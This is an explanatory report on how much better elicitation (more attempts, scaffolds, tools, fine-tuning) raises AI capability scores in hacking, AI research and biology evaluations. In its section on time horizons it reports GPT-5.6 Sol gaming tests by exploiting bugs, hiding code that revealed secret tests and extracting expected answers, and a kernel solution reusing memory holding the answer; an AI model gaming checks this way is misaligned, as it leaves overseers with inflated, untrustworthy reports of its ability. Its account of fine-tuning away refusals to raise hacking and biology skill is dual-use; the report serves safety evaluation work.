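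The size of this headroom depends on how many attempts the original test allowed. A test that reports pass@1 would miss about 25 points. OpenAI counted success within 12 attempts when it tested o3, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so tests like these already include most of the gain.

The other methods produced smaller gains. The 3-point gain from more turns is no larger than the difference between the two starting scores, so it may be noise. Some runs got stuck, including one in which the agent repeated the same reply from its fifth turn until it reached the 60-turn limit. Workflow refinement eliminated badly formatted replies, which had caused about three failures per run. Palisade found much the same when it changed how its agent issued commands.

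The evidence on self-training is inconsistent. Wei and colleagues report that training on 33 successful runs improved the test score, but their count of failed tasks rose slightly, from 16.2 to 16.8. Longer training also made the model's attempts less varied and doubled the number of tasks on which it got stuck repeating itself.

Changes that took little compute helped much less on harder tasks. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 turns increased the average number of tasks solved in one attempt from 2.0 to 2.5 out of 40 on Cybench, and from 5.1 to 6.8 out of 200 on NYU CTF Bench. Extra turns probably helped less here because the model lacked skills that these tasks required.

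### Attacks that allow only one attempt

Repetition works only if the attacker can return the target to its original state. Wei and colleagues call such environments "non-stateful". An attacker who has a copy of a program can run it as often as they like. A live login page is stateful because it may lock the account after several failures. Similarly, a website may block an address that sends suspicious requests. The agent cannot undo these effects, even within a single attempt.

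To estimate the gain in stateful environments, Wei and colleagues counted only the first attempt at each task, which rules out repeated attempts and prompt refinement. The largest remaining gain in the table is 8 points, from workflow refinement, compared with 23 to 26 points when the agent can retry. The budget also runs out faster, because self-training takes 7.1 of the 8 hours.

The study only rescored the same tasks, so it did not test how an agent behaves when a target locks it out. Developers need separate results for one attempt and for many. The result for many attempts matters even for attacks on live systems, because an attacker can get around part of the restriction by copying the target's software and practising offline. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei also gives a legal reason to measure such changes, because US negligence law considers whether a risk was foreseeable and a $36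 modification is easy to foresee.

### OpenAI's training of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried a much more powerful method before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing. They trained one version for biology and another for hacking using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. Both versions also complied with hazardous requests.

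| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Training aim | Answer expert questions and find errors in laboratory protocols, using a web browser | Solve 264 capture-the-flag tasks, using a command line and a web browser |
| Main change | From about 0% to above the 20% expert baseline on one set of written questions, with gains on many other tests | A slight rise on professional-level tasks, within the margin of error |
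| Hardest tests | Still below experts at finding errors in protocols | 0% on five simulated networks unless the model received hints |
| Web browsing | One of the two main sources of improvement | Useful in 4% of cases, and not tried in 74% |
| Comparison with o3 | One point higher on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the rest | Lower on capture-the-flag tasks, equal at 0% on the networks without hints |

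On four external biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the trained model scored about the same as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group also judged the trained versions of gpt-oss to be below "High" in both fields.

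Wallace and colleagues also tried cheaper ways to improve the hacking model. They trained it on successful runs by a stronger OpenAI model, and they had it propose several next steps and pick the best. Neither added more than four percentage points. To see what repetition alone could do, they fitted the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If α is 1, attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, an attacker needs four attempts to gain what two independent ones would give. The fitted curve implies that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level tasks. This is affordable for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but it would be conspicuous on a live system.

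The study did not properly cover chemistry or AI research. OpenAI groups chemistry with biology, and although the training data included some chemistry, the reported tests concern biology. Wallace and colleagues did not train a version for AI research. They thought gpt-oss probably had little hidden ability there, because its original training had included many software and research tasks. METR's fine-tuning of GPT-4o to write kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips, tests that assumption more directly.

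### Why biology gained more than hacking

OpenAI's study is a rare test of two domains under one design. It found a larger gain in biology than in hacking, which contradicts the prediction that tasks needing tools have more headroom. But the two baselines were not equivalent. The released model refused nearly all of the written questions about biological threats, so it scored about 0% on them, while it never refused the hacking tests. If a developer already tests a version without refusals, its baseline would include the part of the biology gain that comes from removing them.

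Refusals cannot explain all of the improvement, because they were common on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests. The other main source was web browsing, which is consistent with the step-chain argument because search lets the model fill gaps in its knowledge. The hacking model already had a command line, the tool it needed most, and its developers had trained it extensively to work as an agent.

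The hacking failures also look fixable. Wallace and colleagues saw gpt-oss waste time on slow commands, make errors when calling tools and abandon promising approaches. Their scaffolds were simple, and they acknowledge that a system with better memory or several cooperating agents might do better. So their result is good evidence that more training of this kind added little to gpt-oss, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that the model's hacking ability had no headroom.

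Biology may have had further headroom too. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data, and Wallace and colleagues suggest that adding it back might raise scores. One reason for doubt is that gpt-oss matched o4-mini on biology, even though o4-mini had received about twice as much biology data from some sources. Filtering may also remove less than developers intend, since Scale AI reports that hazardous knowledge can persist in the hidden layers of specialised biology models.

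The study's scores are lower bounds, not the worst cases its title describes. OpenAI's training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI was also testing its own model and used the results in deciding to release it, so replication by outsiders would be especially valuable.

### Results from other models

Other open models have gained much more from training on hacking. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on 486 successful runs. With one attempt per task, its score rose from 65.9% to 83.5% on InterCode-CTF and from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench. In the earlier Cyber-Zero project, Zhuo and colleagues trained the same model on 9,464 simulated runs and got similar results.

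The difference most likely arose because gpt-oss had already received much of the agent training that Qwen3 lacked. Stronger teachers do not seem to explain it, because OpenAI also trained on a stronger model's runs. The scoring may explain some of it, since OpenAI counted success within 12 attempts. Training that makes a model succeed on its first attempt instead of its fifth would raise Zhuo's scores but not OpenAI's. The number of runs also matters. A smaller Qwen3 model gained nothing from 100 runs, which suggests that the 33 runs in Wei's self-training experiment were too few.

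No 2026 study appears to have repeated either main experiment with newer models. Meta could have done so when it assessed an open coding model, but its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* leaves out malicious fine-tuning because Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is hard to defend for hacking, where Wei's methods need little expertise, and it does not hold for a well-funded group. Meta plans to include malicious fine-tuning in later assessments.

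Meta saw several "soft refusals" on Cybench, in which gpt-oss described a general strategy without carrying it out. Meta thought these might have contributed to the model's score of zero on the hardest tasks. OpenAI found that gpt-oss never refused hacking tasks, but a search for outright refusals could miss such answers. Even if soft refusals also occurred in OpenAI's baseline, training the model to comply did little to raise its score.

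### Whether training reveals or adds ability

A higher score after training counts as headroom only if the model already had the ability before training. Evaluators can check this by giving the original model many attempts at the problems that the trained model newly solves. If the original sometimes succeeds, training has made an existing ability more reliable, which researchers call sharpening. If it never succeeds, training may have added a new ability, although a few hundred failures cannot prove that the original would always fail.

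In mathematics, training often only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model solved only after training. The original model solved about 24% of them on one random attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Training can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised one model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633.

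In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@32 on school mathematics when applied directly to the base model, but lowered it when applied after training on worked examples. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new ability only as part of a larger system that includes search, interaction or new information. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question of whether reinforcement learning creates new ability as still open.

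Agents may be different because they can gather information as they work. Finding the nationality of a film's director, for example, takes two searches, and the second depends on the result of the first. An agent limited to one search cannot make up for the missing second one by repeating the first. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. On 100 questions of this type, a trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts per question, and the original model solved 77.

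Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do, but a net gain of four questions is weak evidence. The trained model gained five questions and lost one. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three, so changes of this size can occur by chance. *KARL* (2026) found a larger effect: a trained search agent scored higher in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. However, sixteen attempts may be too few to show everything the base model could do.

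Nobody has run this check in full on the hacking and biology results. Zhuo's runs came from other models, some of which had received hints from published solutions, so training on them could well have taught Qwen3 new techniques. Whether training teaches an ability or draws out an existing one hardly affects the danger of an open-weight model, because an attacker who retrains it gets the ability either way. The difference matters more for a closed model, because outsiders may be able to improve the agent but cannot train the weights unless the developer sells that service or someone steals the weights.

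A hacker can get much of the benefit of sharpening by retrying, but someone with a laboratory question usually can't tell which answer is right, so retrying can't replace training that puts the right answer first. Majority voting is no substitute either, since gpt-oss did no better on the two biology tests Wallace and colleagues tried when they took the most common of several answers.

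## Tests of autonomous AI research

Tests of AI research have shown large headroom when a program can score the result. In 2025, METR re-ran a test in which models write faster programs for AI chips, and a better agent raised the average speed-up from 5% to 81%. No program can score open-ended research. Peer reviewers have accepted at least two papers written largely by AI, but in a closer test in 2026, expert reviewers rejected both papers produced by agents with generous budgets. AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research their models do. These figures cover real work, but outsiders can check little of it.

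### METR's re-run of KernelBench

In KernelBench, a model is given working code for part of a neural network and must produce a faster version with the same outputs, which usually requires writing new kernels. METR scored each task by dividing the running time of the original code by that of the model's best version. If no attempt beat the original, the task scored 1. METR then took the geometric mean across tasks, which keeps a few huge speed-ups from dominating the average.

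Three models from the original leaderboard, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, achieved an average speed-up of only 1.05 when the best answer from any of them counted. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, published in February 2025, reports that the same models reached 1.81 with a better agent. METR calls this 15 times higher, but that figure compares only the gains above 1, which were about 0.05 and 0.81. The new programs were about 1.7 times as fast as those in the original test.

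A developer who trusted the first result of 1.05 would have had no reason to use a model for this work. PyTorch, the software library used to write the original code, includes a tool that speeds up code automatically, and that tool did better.

The original test cost less than $1 per task and used very little scaffolding. METR spent up to $35 per task. Its agent worked on eight attempts at once. Whenever one finished, the agent started a new attempt from either the original code or a finished attempt, guided by how fast each ran. Each model could make 300 attempts per task, except o1, which got 40 because it cost eight times as much. An automatic check compared every program's outputs with the original's. METR also gave the models documentation for the two languages people usually write kernels in. The whole project took about four engineer-weeks.

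METR attributes the improvement mainly to the scaffold and the prompts. The effect of extra attempts is hard to separate from these because each attempt could build on earlier ones. Speed-ups were still rising at 200 to 300 attempts, so the 1.81 speed-up is a lower bound on what the models could do, and o1 in particular might have achieved more with more than 40 attempts.

METR also changed the tasks, so the comparison is not strictly like-for-like. It removed 45 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench's first three levels, left out the fourth level, and added 14 harder tasks based on recent models such as DeepSeek-V3. These changes probably did not inflate the gain, because many of the removed tasks had been too easy to speed up. In some, the answer barely depended on the input, so a program could store it.

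An agent that searches for the highest score will also find flaws in the scoring. METR excluded 17 solutions whose speed it could not measure properly and another that had apparently reused memory still holding the correct answer. A false 30-fold speed-up on one of METR's roughly 219 tasks would raise the geometric mean by less than 2%, but the same error on a seven-task test would raise it by more than 60%.

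### Fine-tuning, and what the kernel results leave out

METR also trained GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions to the easier tasks and tested it on the 14 new ones. This modest amount of training closed almost the whole gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini, a newer reasoning model. The result casts some doubt on OpenAI's untested assumption that gpt-oss had little hidden ability in AI research.

This is only weak evidence, though. METR warns that the sample was small, and the trained model still did much worse on the tasks based on DeepSeek-V3 than on the others. The 1,200 solutions came from all of METR's agents, some of which used stronger models than GPT-4o, so the training may have taught GPT-4o new techniques as well as drawing out ones it already had.

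The benchmark is also much easier than the work of expert kernel engineers. The starting code is simple and unoptimised, and everything runs on one chip. METR did not time people on the same tasks. Its agents failed to adapt FlashAttention 2, a well-known kernel by leading experts, to new constraints. METR estimates that a leading company spends about five engineer-years on making each model design run efficiently. The re-run showed that a cheap test had missed a lot of ability on small tasks, but METR cautioned that this did not show that agents could automate kernel engineering.

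All these scores are now out of date. By April 2026, Anthropic had a similar internal test, in which models make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that scores on it rose from about 3 times the original speed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The rise compares different models, so it measures progress rather than headroom, but it does make the 1.81 from early 2025 a poor guide to current models.

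### RE-Bench and the choice of time limit

Unlike KernelBench, the earlier RE-Bench, by Wijk and colleagues at METR, includes human scores. It consists of seven machine learning engineering problems, each scored automatically. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR designed the problems so that most experts could make progress given a full eight hours.

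Wijk and colleagues found that whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time limit. When both had two hours in total, the best agents of late 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

How testers divided the time also affected the results. Agents did best when testers split their hours into many short runs and counted only the best result. Eight hours, for example, can be one long run or sixteen 30-minute runs. The agents of 2024 tended to get stuck in a long run and waste the rest of it, while people improved steadily as they learned more about a problem. RE-Bench scores each run automatically, so it is easy to choose the best of sixteen. A test that allowed only a single eight-hour run would have underestimated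 these agents.

Newer agents can use long runs better, as AISI's experiments with token budgets showed for hacking, but they still do not always use the time they have. On PostTrainBench, where an agent trains a small model to answer questions, the organisers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Without this prompt, which is about the simplest elicitation possible, the score would have reflected when the agent stopped.

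Many of these tests no longer separate the best models. In CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that scores rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. METR now combines RE-Bench with other software tasks to estimate a time horizon, and this measure has also reached the end of its range. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The journalist Timothy Lee, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), notes that the second estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the suite had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do.

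### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and could not get a usable number. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed a secret set of tests. In another, the model extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

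METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, its time horizon is nearly seven working weeks.

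The three answers differ so much because each treats cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers leave those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The testers cannot tell whether the model would have succeeded in the four cheating runs if it had worked honestly, so its true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If it cheats in every run, leaving those runs out removes the task from the results. METR lost several of its most informative long tasks this way.

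Testers cannot tell elicitation headroom from score inflation in this data. If GPT-5.6 Sol could have solved many of those tasks honestly, 11.3 hours is too low and the difference is headroom. If it cheated because it could not solve them, the higher figures are inflated. METR thinks that how often a model cheats also depends on the wording of the prompt and the tasks. Testers could measure headroom properly by fixing the bugs, explicitly forbidding the exploits, and rerunning the same tasks, counting only honest solutions.

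METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of others. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the assumption that the model resembles its predecessors. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post, although METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

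### Open-ended research and its reviewers

Every test described so far has a score that an agent can try to raise. Actual research also requires choosing a question, deciding what evidence would answer it and noticing when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer. The paper's own authors, who know the question better than almost anyone, then review what the agent produces.

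The tests used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits, its own virtual machine and full internet access. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that works with models from different companies.

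The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the unclear writing and the conclusions, which went beyond the evidence.

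The agents' first ideas were good, and both reviewers thought the ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them quickly and settled for weaker ones. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. When software reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds.

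### How well Kirgis and colleagues elicited the models

The two rejections are a negative finding, but the study contains several hints about how much elicitation could change it. In trial runs with reasoning switched off, the agents did worse, skimming the literature and writing papers too poor to send to the reviewers. The scaffold also mattered. Kirgis and colleagues dropped an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Codex, because it could not use OpenClaw effectively.

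Larger budgets would probably have helped little. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though they could check the balance at any time. With an extra day, one agent ran one last failed experiment and the other revised its draft. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold based on the trial runs, but the model's changes did not address the main problems.

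The researchers also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The first agent had spent its budget too slowly, but this one spent too fast and used up the $3,000 in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset than the first agent had, but made most of the same mistakes. This makes it less likely that a faulty scaffold explains the rejections, although the check covered only one paper and got less preparation than the main runs.

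The study has other weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have affected the design. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in this kind of research. The agents had six days to do their work, while the original authors had spent months on their papers.

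Kirgis and colleagues did not try the method that worked best in the kernel tests, which is to make many attempts and keep the best. That method needs a reliable way to compare attempts. The software reviewers might provide one, since they found many of the same faults as the human experts. But all of them rejected every paper, except for one lenient tool that recommended accepting early drafts. Without a good paper to test them on, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the stricter reviewers can recognise quality or simply reject everything. If the reviewers are reliable, open-ended research could have a great deal of headroom.

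### What companies measure in their own research

Companies see agents do far more AI research than any outside test can include. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates, and they propose tracking other signs, such as how a company divides its research spending between people and computing. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observes that, for now, such information depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

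In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday by mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

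OpenAI's success rates are more informative about ability. They rose between January and July at most levels of difficulty. But someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. An automated classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. If most of those were failures, the true success rates are lower than reported.

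Anthropic published its own measure the same month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which rates each area of its research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude is not fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic derived the ratings from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

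Such figures measure how people use a model, which can change even when the model does not. A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may reflect new models, better internal tools or researchers who trust the agents more. Only the last two would be headroom. Data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show some sign of this headroom. Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest working sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic concluded that existing models could work more independently than people let them.

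### From more code to faster progress

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but acknowledged that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to this increase. Assuming the code was as good as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

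Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and guesses, with low confidence, that AI sped up their work by about 1.55 times. Overall progress should speed up by less, because experiments still take time and computing power. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the slowest step as Claude writes more code.

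METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, staff and unreleased models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check so far. The main result, as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic's models now improve on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with wide uncertainty, but is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

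The result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi. METR said that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders who had only public models and documents would therefore have underestimated AI's contribution.

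METR's conclusion is still hard to check because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify but argued, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details would help others speed up too. METR also warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

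In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

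### The case that AI research has the most headroom

Research projects are the longest tasks that evaluators give to agents. According to the step-chain argument, the ratio between scores with good and poor elicitation grows with the number of steps, so a project that takes weeks has more room for improvement than a hacking exercise that takes hours. Agents also waste most of their resources on long projects. An agent has probably not shown its best work if it spends less than half its money and submits a paper that its own reviewer has rejected.

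The tests are also expensive. AISI's long hacking runs cost about $10 on average, while Kirgis and colleagues budgeted $3,000 per project, excluding computing. Experts then needed days to review each paper. Ten attempts at one question could cost $30,000 and produce ten papers to review. Evaluators will therefore tend to make one or two attempts, which leaves more headroom unmeasured than in a test they can repeat cheaply.

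AI companies have strong reasons to pay for better elicitation. METR estimated that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of model output a day at public prices. A company can spread the cost of a good scaffold over thousands of projects, whereas an evaluator builds one for a single study. Few hackers and hardly any would-be makers of biological weapons could invest as much in elicitation.

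OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Sol's 81-page system card does not mention this. The omission is small, but it suggests that published tests can miss such work.

### The case against

Daily use should also reduce headroom, at least for the developer. Thousands of people try agents on AI research every day and have good reason to find out what works. An ability to design biological weapons could go unnoticed for years because almost nobody asks for it, but the company would soon notice if a model could improve training code. Developers also train their models on this kind of work, so a scaffold can add less. The remaining gap may be mostly between what the company knows and what it publishes.

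Research judgement is harder to elicit because nobody can check it quickly. A program can time a kernel in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, so retrying helps little. Anthropic tested judgement directly by comparing models' proposals for the next research step with what its researchers had done, and the models' proposals won 64% of the time. However, Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic had chosen 129 moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, and a fair comparison would include ordinary moments too.

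Some apparent headroom may also come from cheating. An agent with more attempts and time has more chances to find a flaw in the scoring, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Kirgis and colleagues used human judges to assess the papers and found no significant cheating, and the agents quickly dropped attractive claims that their experiments did not support. The risk is therefore greatest on automatically scored tests, which also show the largest gains.

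### Weighing the two sides

The evidence supports large headroom in scored engineering work, but does not show that AI research has more than any other field. METR's kernel result cannot be ranked against Project Naptime's because a speed-up has no upper limit, while a hacking score cannot exceed 1. In both cases, the models could check their answers and try again, and the original tests were weak. On this evidence, AI research and hacking look similar where a program can score the work.

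Researchers have measured much less headroom in open-ended research, but two papers and a handful of runs are too few to rule it out. How much this matters depends on the extent to which AI progress relies on open-ended questions rather than steady improvement on well-defined goals, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. METR's work at Anthropic, where progress roughly doubled while people still made the main research decisions, suggests that well-defined work is enough to matter. Even a correct finding that a model cannot write a good paper on its own could therefore give little reassurance about how much the model speeds up research.

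The most useful missing test would give one model the same research tasks twice, first in a public scaffold and then with the best tools its developer uses internally. Half the tasks would have automatic scores, and expert reviewers who did not know which scaffold produced each result would score the other half. Embedded outside evaluators, whom Anthropic has promised to admit, would be well placed to run the test.

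## Biology and chemistry tests with and without tools

Evaluators test biology by asking a model questions about laboratory work, or by running it as an agent that must produce something, such as a DNA design or a script for a laboratory robot. On both kinds of test, leading models now outscore most or all of the experts who have taken them. Web search and code execution greatly raise scores on some biology tasks, but scores on others stay low. The remaining headroom is hard to measure because some models refuse to attempt the most hazardous tasks. Published chemistry tests are mostly written questions, and none appears to have been re-run with better tools in the way hacking tests have.

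### Question sets and expert scores

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical virology, many of them with images. It focuses on troubleshooting experiments and leaves out openly hazardous material. *AI and biological risk*, an essay on capability thresholds, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT and beat every expert who had taken it. The model also beat nearly all the experts on three related tests covering molecular biology, high-risk human pathogens and rare specialist knowledge, with scores from 53% to 65%. Experts often answered only some of the questions, so the comparison is less exact than the percentiles suggest.

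A model that scores 52% on a test can beat every expert and still leave 48 points for better elicitation to recover. Those points matter less for a decision about safeguards than they would have a few years ago, because a developer whose model already outscores every virologist can't conclude that it lacks virology knowledge. A developer who still thinks the model is safe has to argue that it can't use that knowledge, which agent tasks and laboratory trials test more directly.

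Published scores on the VCT are also not always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 questions that need images and warns against reading its result as a score on the full test. It also gives the test's total as 279 questions, fewer than SecureBio does.

Many older questions have become too easy to reveal headroom. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a report from the research institute RAND, used item response theory to see which tasks still tell models apart. This method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

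1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

When θ equals b, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and raising θ by 1 lifts it to 73%. On an easy question, where θ starts 4 above b, the same rise lifts the chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Better elicitation could therefore add 23 percentage points on hard questions and about one on easy ones. Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer give useful information, and that recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks.

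Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that all the publicly described biology benchmarks saturated quickly, including those designed to measure practical laboratory skill. It describes most other evaluations as too opaque to judge.

### The same tasks with and without tools

The most direct evidence on tools comes from LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology research tasks, and its successor. One part of LAB-Bench consists of questions about details that usually appear in a single scientific paper. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta gave models these questions first without any context and then with a search tool. The tool raised scores greatly, and this was the only part of the evaluation on which models reached human expert level.

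The comparison favored the tool, because the tool searched a collection that contained every paper the questions came from. A model on the open internet would first have to find the right paper among millions. But the score without the tool is a poor measure of ability, since it mostly depends on whether the model happened to remember an obscure result.

Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 1,900 harder, more realistic tasks for *LABBench2*. They replaced most multiple-choice questions with open ones and often required the model to find its own source. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46% from the original benchmark, depending on the model and the type of task. They then ran frontier models without tools and again with web search and code execution.

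| Type of task | Result with tools |
|---|---|
| Questions about papers, patents and clinical trials | Large improvement |
| Handling DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments | Large improvement, with smaller differences between models |
| Questions about a paper's supplementary files | Some improvement, but well below questions about the main text |
| Reading a figure after finding the paper | Still weak |
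| Looking up records in specialised databases | Still among the hardest tasks |

Biology questions therefore have headroom when testers withhold tools, and it is largest where the model needs to find a text or calculate exactly. Tools made the biggest difference on some of the calculations, such as enzyme reaction rates. A model makes copying errors when it works through a long DNA sequence without tools, and it can avoid them by running a short program. According to the step-chain argument, tools should prevent this sort of error.

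Models may be capable of more on the tasks that stayed hard. Web search and code execution are general tools, but biologists also have specialised software for editing sequences and querying databases. Laurent and colleagues expect such software to help models too, but they did not test it. Their results on figures also show that models often struggle to find information rather than to understand it. Models read figures well when given the image, worse when they had to find it within a paper, and worst when they had to find the paper as well.

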